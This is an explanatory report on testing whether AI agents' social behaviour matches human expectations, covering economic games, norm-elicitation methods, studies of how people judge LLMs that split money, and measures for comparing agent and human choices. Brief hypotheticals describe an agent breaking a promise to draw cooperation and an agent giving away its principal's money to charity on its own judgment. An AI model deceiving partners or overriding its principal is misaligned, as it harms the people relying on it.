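# Psychological alignment of AI agents with human social expectations, and how to test it

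## What psychological alignment means and the games used to study it

Psychological alignment is the match between an AI agent's social behaviour and what people expect of a partner in its position. An AI agent here means an AI system that makes decisions that affect others. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. When an agent answers an offer, divides a bill or makes a promise on someone's behalf, it is usually dealing with another person, who has a view of what it should do.

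Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied a very simple case. Participant A has £10 to divide with a stranger, participant B. A has an LLM choose the split, and B has no say in it. They asked people in the UK how socially appropriate each of eleven splits would be, from nothing for B to the full £10, and asked a separate group to judge the same splits with A deciding in person. A is the principal, the person the LLM acts for. Most work on AI systems is about whether A gets what A wants. Psychological alignment also covers how the transaction looks to B.

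### Three things the term can mean

The term "psychological alignment" has no settled definition. *Psychological Alignment as a Distinct Safety Domain* (Wallace) uses it for mental-health software, where a psychologically aligned system holds back reflexive reassurance from an anxious user, as a clinician would. Other papers use related terms. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses "personality alignment" to mean fitting a model's responses to an individual user. *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept alignment" and checks whether a model sorts the items of 43 psychological questionnaires as the questionnaires do. The term closest to this report's subject is "behavioral alignment", which *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and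 colleagues, 2024) uses to mean that models and people are similar in what drives their actions and in how those actions change over time.

As a working definition, an AI agent is psychologically aligned when it cooperates, shares and reciprocates as people expect a social partner in its position to do. This could describe three different properties: the agent does what people would do in its place, it does what people judge right in its place, or it behaves so that people cooperate with it in return.

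In the £10 case, behaving as people do is different from meeting their norm. If the LLM gives B £2.80, it resembles people on average. The economist Christoph Engel pooled 129 papers on this kind of task in a 2011 meta-analysis and found a mean gift of about 28%. But the LLM falls short of the norm, because when researchers ask people which split is most appropriate, the usual answer is half each. If it always gives £5, it meets the norm but imitates people poorly, since only about 17% of the people in Engel's data divided the money equally.

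This game cannot test whether the agent draws cooperation, because B has nothing to do. If B could refuse the split and leave both sides with nothing, B might reject even an appropriate offer. People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, which *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) calls the machine penalty. An agent can also draw cooperation by breaking a norm that nearly everyone holds. For example, it might promise B that it will do its half of a joint job, then do nothing after B has relied on the promise and done the other half.

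Whether an agent draws cooperation also depends on more than the agent itself. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats cooperation as a property of the wider human–machine system that depends on expectations, norms, incentives and organisational structures. On that view, an agent that behaves the same way throughout could do well with one group of partners and badly with another, so its score means little without a description of those partners.

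### Two kinds of expectation

The word "expect" in the working definition is ambiguous, which matters for testing. It can refer to an empirical expectation, which is a belief about what others will do, or a normative expectation, which is a belief about what others think one ought to do. B might predict that A's agent will hand over £1, but also believe that most people think it should hand over £5. If the agent gives £3, it exceeds B's empirical expectation but falls short of B's normative one.

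Johnson and Mislin use corruption as an example in *Cultures of Kindness*, following work by Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao. An official considering a bribe weighs the belief that others condemn bribery against the observation that others take bribes. Bicchieri and Xiao told people who were about to divide money what others did and what others approved of. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow what others did.

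An agent acts appropriately when it meets normative expectations. Whether it resembles people depends on what people really do. This is easy to confuse with meeting B's empirical expectations, but B can be wrong about what people do, and can also predict one behavior from humans and another from machines.

The phrase "in its position" also matters because norms depend on roles and circumstances. An equal split is the usual norm for a windfall, but people see the receiver as less deserving if the giver had to work for the money. It is harder to predict from theory alone how the norm changes when an LLM takes the giver's place. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that people might exempt an LLM from human moral roles or might hold it to the norm more strictly.

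### Why obedience and good values are not enough

If A instructs the agent to keep all £10 and the agent complies, B gets nothing. An aligned agent wouldn't necessarily disobey, because people also expect a representative to be loyal. They accept, for example, that a lawyer argues for one side. An evaluator has to check separately whether the agent obeyed A and whether it treated B as people expect.

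Psychological alignment also differs from having good values. Xie and colleagues observe that existing definitions of alignment mostly concern values, with the aim of making models safe and helpful. An agent with admirable values might decide that £10 would do more good if spent on mosquito nets and send it all to a charity. That choice would be right under some ethical theories, but A and B would both feel robbed. Expectations can also be bad. In an office where everybody pays the customary bribe, an agent that pays it too does what people there predict, so a finding that it "behaves as expected" doesn't show that it behaves well. Psychological alignment is therefore worth measuring, but it isn't a full account of how an agent should behave.

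### The five games

Since the definition concerns conduct, researchers can test for psychological alignment without inspecting the model's internals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue for this approach in general, which involves observing what agents do in particular settings, intervening, and seeing what changes. The standard instrument for testing social conduct is the economic game, a decision task with set rules in which players' choices affect each other's payoffs. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, list what economists use each game to study: dictator games for altruism, ultimatum games for fairness in distribution, trust games for honesty with entrusted money, and prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games for cooperation.

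Each game has a benchmark, the choice a purely selfish player would make. Camerer and Fehr, in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, call people self-interested if they do not care about the outcomes of others. Such players are usually also assumed to reason well and to expect the same of everyone else. Real people depart from this benchmark in all five games.

**Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs (the row player's first in each cell):

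| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A selfish player therefore defects whatever the other does, and two selfish players end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In one-shot laboratory versions, roughly a third to a half of people cooperate anyway, though the rate varies widely between experiments.

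Repeating the game changes the reasoning. If selfish players know which round is last, they defect in it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. If they don't know when the game will end, even selfish players may benefit from cooperating, because defecting now could lose them their partner's cooperation later. Experimenters can also let the players talk first, as in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish player ignores it. People do take promises into account, which makes the version with talk a natural test of whether an agent keeps its word.

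The **public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Say four players hold 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in the pot returns only 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. If all four give everything, each ends with 32, and if nobody gives, each keeps 20. But a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44 and leaves the others with 24. People typically begin by contributing around half of what they have, and contributions fall over repeated rounds. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2002 that many players will spend their own money to punish those who hold back, and that contributions stay up when such punishment is allowed.

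The **dictator game** is the £10 case without the AI. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money, and the other must accept the split. A selfish dictator keeps everything. In Engel's data, about 36% of dictators did so, and about 5% gave everything away.

Economists often explain the giving by adding the discomfort of breaking a norm to the dictator's calculation. In the simplified form that Niszczota and Antoniou use, a person who falls short of the norm gets

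u = x − γ(c − c*)²

where x is the money the person keeps, c is how much they give, c* is how much the norm requires, and γ (gamma) is how strongly they care about following norms. A person who meets or exceeds the norm simply gets x. Take £10, a norm of £5 and a γ of 0.25. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.25 × 25, or 3.75. Giving £5 is worth 5. Giving £3 is worth 7 − 0.25 × 4, which is 6, and no other whole-pound gift does better. With a γ below about 0.11 the same person would keep the lot, and with a γ above 1 they would split evenly. So one shared norm can produce the whole spread from nothing to half, provided people differ in how much they mind breaking it. (The few who give everything away need some other explanation.) The formula also shows why people's conduct is a poor guide to their norms: the dictator who gives £3 may agree completely that £5 is right.

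In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the offer was larger and when the sum being split was larger.

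A proposer who offers 40% in the ultimatum game may be trying to avoid a rejection rather than being generous, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) note in *Trust Games and Beyond*. The dictator game removes that motive because the recipient cannot reject the offer, and the lower average there suggests that part of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. Rejections are harder to explain by selfishness, because a responder who turns down £2 gives up that money to deny the proposer £8.

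**Trust game.** In the original version, by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, a sender with $10 passes any part of it to a receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The receiver then returns as much of the tripled money as they like. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $7, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver gains $8. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this passes nothing, and neither benefits from the tripling.

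People do much better than this. Across 84 replications, Johnson and Mislin found that senders passed 51% of their money on average, and across the 75 that recorded returns, receivers gave back 37% of what they had available. When the money sent is tripled, a 37% return gives the sender about $1.10 for each dollar, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even. But the average share sent ranged from 9% to 89% across replications, and differences in experimental procedure accounted for about 40% of the variance. The larger published version of the analysis, Johnson and Mislin (2011), *Trust games*, covered 162 replications and found that the amount sent depended partly on whether the counterpart was simulated. Any comparison between an AI agent and people in this game therefore has to specify the people, the rules and the counterpart.

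The amount sent is also not a pure measure of trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by James Cox in which some senders played the ordinary game and others played a version in which the receiver could not return any money. Senders passed $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in the other. More than half of what looks like trust may therefore be willingness to give, encouraged by the tripling. Similarly, receivers returned $4.94 on average after a sender had trusted them, and gave $2.06 when they received the same amount without any act of trust.

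### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers usually use these games to estimate social preferences, the weight a decision-maker's choices give to other people's payoffs or to fairness. Preferences can be stated or revealed. A stated preference is what a person or model says it values or would choose. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the choices the person or model makes. If A tells a friend that windfalls should be split evenly, that is a stated preference. If A then receives £10 and keeps £8, the revealed preference is for a different split. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) apply this distinction from economics and marketing to language models. They note that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences appear under the constraints and trade-offs of an actual choice.

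An AI agent's "preference" is a compact summary of how its choices vary with the payoffs, and using the term doesn't require assuming that an LLM wants anything. But the summary has to hold when the wording changes. To study revealed preferences, Chen and colleagues ask which action the system chooses under given incentives, and whether it makes the same choice when the wording changes but the payoffs do not. For example, "Give B £4" and "keep £6 for A" describe the same split of £10. If an agent picks the split under one wording and avoids it under the other, the evaluator has learned something about how it responds to wording but little about its attitude to B.

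Even a stable choice can have more than one explanation. An agent that offers £4 in the ultimatum game may be giving weight to B's payoff, or it may be trying to avoid a refusal. The evaluator can find out by running the dictator game, in which B cannot refuse, with the same sum and checking whether the agent still gives £4.

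## Finding out what people expect of an AI agent

To find out whether an agent met people's expectations, an evaluator must first measure those expectations. If the evaluator simply asks people how much the agent should give B, some will report a private opinion that few others share, or whatever makes them look generous, and they lose nothing by doing so. Asking for people's own opinions also doesn't measure their normative expectations, which are about what *other* people approve of.

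### Paying people to match each other's ratings

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), introduced a method that gets around both problems. In outline:

1. The researchers describe a situation and list every action open to the person in it. For a dictator with $10, that means eleven possible gifts, from nothing to the full $10.
2. Participants, who don't play the game themselves, rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
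3. The researchers pick one action at random and find its most common rating in the session. Everyone who gave that rating gets a bonus ($5 or $10 in the original study).
4. They code the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

The bonus rewards participants for guessing how others will answer. A participant who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but knows that most people condemn it, earns more by rating it as wrong. Participants could also match in other ways, such as by all ticking the first box, so the method works only if the shared norm is the most obvious thing to match on. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral midpoint because it would have given participants another obvious answer to choose.

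Their 199 raters came from the participant pools of three American universities. In the ordinary dictator game, the even split had an average rating of 0.87 and keeping everything had −0.80. Giving $4 was rated slightly appropriate, at 0.14, and giving $3 slightly inappropriate, at −0.16. Ratings also fell for gifts above half, down to 0.18 for giving everything away. Raters were divided on that last gift, which 43% called very appropriate and 26% called very inappropriate. An evaluator should look at the spread of ratings as well as the mean, because where people disagree this much there is hardly a norm for an agent to meet.

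Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) tested whether raters' answers depend on their role. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a follow-up with the same main title, they collected ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that role made no difference.

The starting position does matter. Krupka and Weber had some raters judge a variant in which both players begin with $5 and the dictator may give or take. The possible final amounts are the same as in the ordinary game, but leaving the other person with $4 now means taking a dollar, and its rating fell from 0.14 to −0.09. When other people played the two versions for money, the ratings predicted how their choices would differ. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% chose the even split in the ordinary game and 37% in the variant. So an agent that shares more in one of these games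 than in the other may be following the norm rather than behaving erratically. An evaluator can only tell by eliciting ratings for the exact situation the agent faced.

Collecting this many ratings from people takes a lot of work, and language models could help an evaluator choose which situations to study. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' predictions with Americans' ratings of 555 everyday scenarios, made by pairing 37 behaviours with 15 situations. It reports that models can predict such norms better than an individual person can. This is a weaker basis for replacing the raters, because people may apply different norms to machines, and because a model that helps write the standard could then score well against it without anyone having checked what people think.

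### From ratings to a score

Ratings show how appropriate an action is, but not how much anyone will give up to act appropriately. The norm-cost utility described earlier, which Niszczota and Antoniou take from Ernst Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger, accounts for this with a penalty, γ(c − c*)², for falling short of the norm. Because the shortfall is squared, the penalty for missing the norm by £4 is four times the penalty for missing it by £2. There is no penalty for exceeding the norm, so the formula cannot represent someone being too generous.

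Each extra pound a dictator gives costs them £1 and reduces their discomfort at a rate of 2γ(c* − c). The two balance when the amount given is 1/(2γ) below the norm. With a γ of 0.25, that shortfall is £2, whether the norm is £5 or £6. If the amount people expect from LLMs rose from £5 to £6, a dictator with this γ would give £4 instead of £3.

Krupka and Weber used a different utility, in which a person values an action at β times the money it brings plus γ times its average rating. It uses the whole set of ratings, including those for excessive gifts. They estimated from people's choices in the two games that a person would give up $5.66 to take an action rated 1 instead of one rated −1. With data from two earlier experiments included, the estimate was about $5.

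An evaluator doesn't need either utility to score an agent. The simplest score multiplies the rating of each action by how often the agent takes it, and adds up the results. Suppose an agent plays the $10 dictator game 100 times. The agent and its choices are invented, while the ratings are Krupka and Weber's:

| Gift | Average rating | Share of games | Rating × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.87 | 60% | 0.522 |
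| $4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.028 |
| $0 | −0.80 | 20% | −0.160 |
| **Total** | | | **0.39** |

An agent that always splits the money evenly would get the best possible score, 0.87. An agent that gave away $7 every time would score 0.42, slightly above the invented agent in the table, even though its principal would lose most of the money in every game. The average also doesn't show that the invented agent leaves the recipient with nothing in one game out of five. Anyone who publishes a score should also report the full distribution of choices, or at least how often the agent does something that people rate as very inappropriate.

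### How people judge an LLM that divides money

The ratings in that example are for a human dictator. Niszczota and Antoniou used the Krupka–Weber method to test whether people judge an LLM the same way. They ran two experiments in September and October 2025, with 2,658 participants from samples representative of the UK and the US.

The UK experiment, the £10 case described earlier, had 576 raters for the human dictator and 577 for the LLM. In the US, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it was to *reject* each possible offer in an ultimatum game. One group read about two humans, a second about an LLM making the offer, and a third about an LLM deciding whether to accept. The table gives the change in the average rating when an LLM replaces a human. Bold marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for eleven tests.

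| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | LLM makes this split (dictator game) | Human rejects this offer from an LLM | LLM rejects this offer from a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **−0.10** | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 1 | **−0.13** | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| 2 | **−0.17** | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 3 | **−0.18** | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| 4 | **−0.21** | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | **−0.20** | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | **−0.12** | **0.12** | 0.05 |
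| 7 | **−0.10** | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| 8 | −0.06 | **0.15** | 0.02 |
| 9 | −0.05 | **0.17** | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.07 | **0.17** | −0.01 |

**Dividing the money.** Both groups rated the even split (£5) highest, although Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that people would want an LLM to give more than a human. Eight of the eleven splits, including the even one, got lower ratings when an LLM made them. The effect was larger for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient (a Cliff's delta of −0.16 against −0.05, where 0 means that the two groups' ratings don't differ and −1 that every rating of an LLM's split is lower than every rating of a human's).

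These differences are modest, but they matter for scoring. One step on the rating scale is worth 0.67, so a drop of 0.20 is equivalent to three in ten raters moving down a step. If the UK drops also applied to the American ratings, the invented agent's score would fall from 0.39 to about 0.21 even though its behavior hadn't changed.

People judge the LLM more strictly, but it's less clear what they object to. Niszczota and Antoniou read the result as a push towards higher, fairer offers. Yet ratings of the even split fell about as much as ratings of the stingy offers, and more than ratings of keeping everything (which may have had little room to fall, since people already rate it so low). So people seem to object at least partly to delegating the decision at all. The design can't separate this from an objection to the machine, because the human dictator decided in person while the LLM decided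 on someone's behalf. A third group, rating a human assistant who divides the money for the dictator, would show how much of the drop is due to the machine and how much to the delegation.

Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to find it more acceptable to reject low offers in the ultimatum game when they came from an LLM. They found no such effect, but people did find it more acceptable to reject an LLM's generous offers, those that gave the responder more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to an agent being unfair to its own principal. That fits with the loyalty people expect of a representative, but rejecting the offer doesn't help the principal. If the LLM offers 8 out of 10, a rejection costs the principal the remaining 2. Raters may instead have thought that a decent person doesn't profit from what looks like a mistake.

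**Refusing an unfair offer.** The ratings for rejecting an offer hardly depended on whether a human or an LLM rejected it (p = .17 overall, and no significant difference for any single offer). Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines that enforce fairness. This is their most surprising result, because they had expected people to see an LLM as a tool with no business punishing anyone. It is also their least secure result, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that the ratings are equal, and the ratings for offers of 0 to 3, which a fairness enforcer would reject, are all slightly less favorable to the LLM.

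None of this shows how people will act when they face such an agent. In an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a human, and rejected high ones less often. The ratings show the opposite pattern for high offers and no difference for low ones. The experiment's game was repeated and this one wasn't, which may explain some of the conflict, but people also don't always do what they call appropriate.

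### Two public goods experiments that seem to disagree

In the dictator game, the LLM alone decides the outcome. Two experiments from 2026 examined expectations in groups, where an AI is at most one influence among several, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 100 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The fourth player was always a simple program, which the researchers described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. The program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the previous round's average, depending on the group. After each round, players saw the group's total but not who had given what.

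The label made almost no difference. Participants gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less with the AI label, and an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to disregard, ruled out differences of more than 5 tokens. Expectations were just as similar under both labels. Participants thought that others had given about 41 tokens, which was accurate, and that others believed one should give about 46. In both conditions, the second figure was 4 to 5 tokens more than participants actually gave.

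In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran the game once, giving each participant 20 tokens and no feedback. Everyone in the main comparison was told not to use AI. Half were also told that the ban covered their whole group, and the other half that some members might be using AI to decide. Participants contributed an average of 9.53 tokens when the ban covered the whole group and 7.39 tokens, or 22% less, when others might be using AI.

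In the public goods game, participants' estimates of what others considered appropriate also fell, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. The amount they expected others to give barely changed, from 7.79 to 7.28, a difference well within chance. In a "weakest-link" game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, expected effort fell significantly, from 11.4 to 9.4 hours out of 20, and so did actual effort, from 12.6 to 10.4. The evidence that possible AI use lowers what people expect others to do therefore comes from the weakest-link game.

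Some of the disagreement may be noise. The fall in Atella-Suri and Kube's public goods game was 11% of the endowment, but with about 80 people per group the estimate is imprecise. It passed the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test. A true fall of 3% would be compatible with both experiments. Still, differences in the designs could produce a real difference in results.

The most important difference is probably how much information participants had. In a single game without feedback, the announcement about AI is all anyone knows about the group. Mutzner and colleagues' participants saw nine totals before their last decision, and they answered the questions about norms and expectations after all ten rounds, when they could report what had happened. A label should matter most in the first round, but the study's main statistical model leaves that round out because it uses the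 previous round's contributions as a predictor. Average contributions seem to have started at similar levels in both conditions, though, so what participants learned in the early rounds can't be the whole explanation.

Group totals also hide much of what each player does. The other players' contributions did not detectably differ when the fourth player gave everything rather than nothing. If people couldn't pick up a difference of 100 tokens in its behaviour, it's not surprising that they ignored its label. Mutzner and colleagues accept this limit, which is why they call the equivalence "bounded". The statistical model also treats the choices of the three participants in each group as independent, although they reacted to the same totals, so its range for the label's effect is probably too narrow.

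The studies also gave the AI different roles. In Mutzner and colleagues' study, it was one known member of a mostly human group. In Atella-Suri and Kube's study, it was a tool that an unknown number of people might be using but that the participants themselves could not use. Participants may have resented the unequal rules or felt at a disadvantage, and they reported feeling less close to group members who might use AI. They also had little idea what the AI would recommend, which is understandable because chatbots' advice varied. When the researchers put the public goods problem to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast advised giving everything 54 times and nothing 43 times.

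Neither research team asked people what an AI *ought* to contribute. Mutzner and colleagues had people rate contribution levels without saying who was contributing, and Atella-Suri and Kube asked about the group in general. An evaluator testing an agent in this game would have to ask about the AI separately, preferably before anyone has played.

### Which expectations should count

Even with good measurements, someone has to choose whether an agent should aim for what people do, what they think one should do, or what they would all have reason to agree on. These standards are far apart in Mutzner and colleagues' game. The typical contribution was 41 tokens, and people thought that others wanted about 46. But if all four players gave 100, each would end the round with 150, compared with 100 if nobody gave anything, and any other set of contributions would leave at least one player with less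 than 150.

The last of these is the contractualist standard. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should act on the terms that the people affected would accept in a fair negotiation. Everyone should expect to be better off under the agreement than under their best alternative, and nobody should be deceived, manipulated or coerced into accepting it. Other contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. As *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the grounds for rejection must concern what the principle does to particular people, so a gain in total welfare isn't enough to justify the principle.

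Actual negotiation is usually too slow, so Levine and colleagues suggest that an agent approximate it. The agent can simulate what each party would say, which they call virtual bargaining. It can also consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or follow an existing rule, treated as the stored result of earlier agreements. The researchers formalise the ideal as the choice that maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose two people get nothing unless they agree on how to split £10. An even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, and a 7–3 split scores 7 × 3 = 21. Any deal that leaves someone with no gain scores zero.

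It is hard to decide what counts as a gain. If the £10 already belongs to A, every gift is a loss for A, so no split benefits both and the contractualist calculation gives A no reason to share. Yet Krupka and Weber's raters overwhelmingly approved of the even split in that situation, presumably because they didn't think a windfall belonged to the person who received it. Maximising the product can also leave the needier person with less. Suppose A values every pound equally, but B's benefit grows with the square root of the money, so the first few pounds matter most to B. The product is then largest when B gets only £3.33, because B has more to lose from a failed deal and would settle for less.

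Levine and colleagues also tested whether models can reason in this way. They wrote 240 cases for AI agents, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models told to follow rules did poorly on those cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on all of them but gave much longer answers. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist standard, so the experiment shows that models can apply the standard when told to, but not whether the owner of the file would agree. A Krupka–Weber elicitation on the same cases would be a good way to find out.

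Fairness norms differ between societies, which is a problem for all three standards. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran ultimatum, dictator and public goods games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. People didn't play purely selfishly in any of the societies, but their behavior varied much more between societies than it does between groups of students from different countries. Average ultimatum offers ranged from around a quarter of the sum to more than half. People shared more in societies that traded more in markets and where everyday life rewarded cooperation, and the way they played often resembled local customs.

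An agent that copies typical behaviour would have to offer a quarter in one place and half in another. This is defensible when both parties come from the same place, since each gets roughly what they predicted. But copying typical behaviour doesn't determine what to offer when A comes from one society and B from the other.

Elicited norms have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Suppose 60 raters from one society and 40 from another take part in the same session. The most common rating will usually be the majority's, and anyone in the minority who realises this earns more by reporting the majority's view. The minority's norm would then vanish from the data. Researchers can avoid this by eliciting and reporting ratings for each population separately, but little such data exists so far. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants, for example, all lived in the UK or the US. Norms can also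 be bad even when they are stable, and the Centre for Human Progress points out in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) that the sanctions that sustain cooperation also sustain harmful practices. It plans to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness, with contractualism as one candidate.

Contractualism works better for a mixed pair, because it requires terms that both can accept, whatever their customs. But finding those terms requires evidence about the customs. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders turned down offers of *more* than half, apparently because accepting a large gift creates obligations to the giver. An agent that considered only money when simulating the negotiation would make such an offer and expect B to be pleased. Levine and colleagues recognise the need for this evidence and propose collecting the norms of particular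 communities, as well as rules produced by democratic processes.

An agent must also decide what to do when others don't keep to the ideal agreement. If it gives all 100 tokens while the other three players give the typical 41, its principal ends the round with about 84 tokens, down from 100. Few principals would accept that loss to keep to terms that nobody else had agreed to.

Elicited norms are the most suitable of the three standards for testing psychological alignment, because they directly measure what people expect and can be specific to an AI agent in a particular role. Typical behaviour is better kept as a separate comparison. Contractualism is most useful as a reason to overrule a norm, or at least to question who was asked about it. For example, the staff of the bribe-paying office mentioned earlier might well rate it appropriate for an agent to pay bribes. But this also affects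 people who can't afford to pay, so an evaluator who takes contractualism seriously would include them among the raters. Erkut and colleagues found that a rater's role made no difference in a dictator game, although nobody's livelihood depended on the answer in that study.

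## Comparing an agent's choices with those of people

To find out whether an agent behaves as people do, the evaluator has to record how people and the agent each play the same game, then measure the difference. Small decisions at any of these steps can change whether the agent appears more or less cooperative than people.

### Getting an agent to play

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of 826,990 decisions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the procedure went roughly like this:

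1. The prompt gives the model the rules and payoffs in words, the history of earlier rounds, and a request for its next choice. It also states that the game lasts ten rounds.
2. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for "cooperate" and "defect". The software draws the letters at random for each game and shuffles the order of the options in every round, so that a preference for one letter or for the first option cancels out.
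3. The model plays against another model, a copy of itself, or a program that follows a fixed rule. One such rule is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.
4. The evaluator repeats the game, because a model can answer the same prompt differently, and calculates how often the model cooperated.
5. The evaluator compares that rate with a human baseline, which is data from people who played the game.

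Skipping the shuffling in step 2 can make a result impossible to interpret. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) called cooperation "Blue" and defection "Yellow" throughout, and always listed Blue first. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered B in every round. It may have been cooperating every time, or it may have been picking whichever option came first. The second explanation is plausible because *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a model whose cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the two actions swapped places.

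The choice of partner matters just as much. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds cooperates 100% of the time with a partner who always cooperates, and 10% of the time with one who always defects. Similarly, if one model plays both roles in an ultimatum game and always offers half, the evaluator never sees how it responds to a low offer. Bin Tareaf avoids this by presenting responders with nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each.

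### Why the average is not enough

Suppose half of people give £5 out of £10 and the other half give £1, so the average gift is £3. An agent that always gives £3 matches the average, even though no person gave that amount. To detect this, evaluators compare the whole distribution of the agent's choices with the distribution of people's choices.

One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. Imagine the agent's choices as a pile of earth on a line from £0 to £10. The distance is the least work it takes to rearrange that pile into the human one, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves. Here half of the pile moves £2 down and half moves £2 up, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. In general,

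W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

where F(x) is the share of people who give x or less and G(x) is the same share for the agent. Between £1 and £5 these shares always differ by 0.5, which again gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, divide the distance by the range of possible answers so that they can compare games. That would make it 0.2.

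The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distributions one option at a time:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the share of people who choose an option and q is the share of the agent's choices that fall on it. It takes no account of how close two options are. If people give £5, an agent that gives £4 does as badly as one that gives £10. This suits answers with no natural order, such as the options in a survey about spending. The formula also becomes infinite if the agent never makes a choice that some people make, so Saxena and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into everything before they calculate it.

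Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) use a third measure in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They randomly draw one choice from the agent and one from a person, and the agent wins if its choice is the more common of the two among people.

The table shows all three for invented agents in the £5-or-£1 example, using natural logarithms and the 1% adjustment for the KL divergence. Lower is better in the last three columns.

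| Agent | Average gift | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence | Turing-test pairings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives £3 | £3 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 100% |
| Always gives £5 | £5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Picks a whole number of pounds from 0 to 10 at random | £5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 82% |

Which agent looks most human depends on the measure. The Wasserstein distance is the same for any fixed gift between £1 and £5, so it doesn't distinguish the first two agents. The random agent does best on KL divergence because it sometimes makes each of the choices people make. An agent that always gives £5 passes the Turing test, even though half of people give £1. An evaluator can use the Turing test to check whether single choices look normal, but needs one of the other two measures to check whether the agent's choices vary as people's do.

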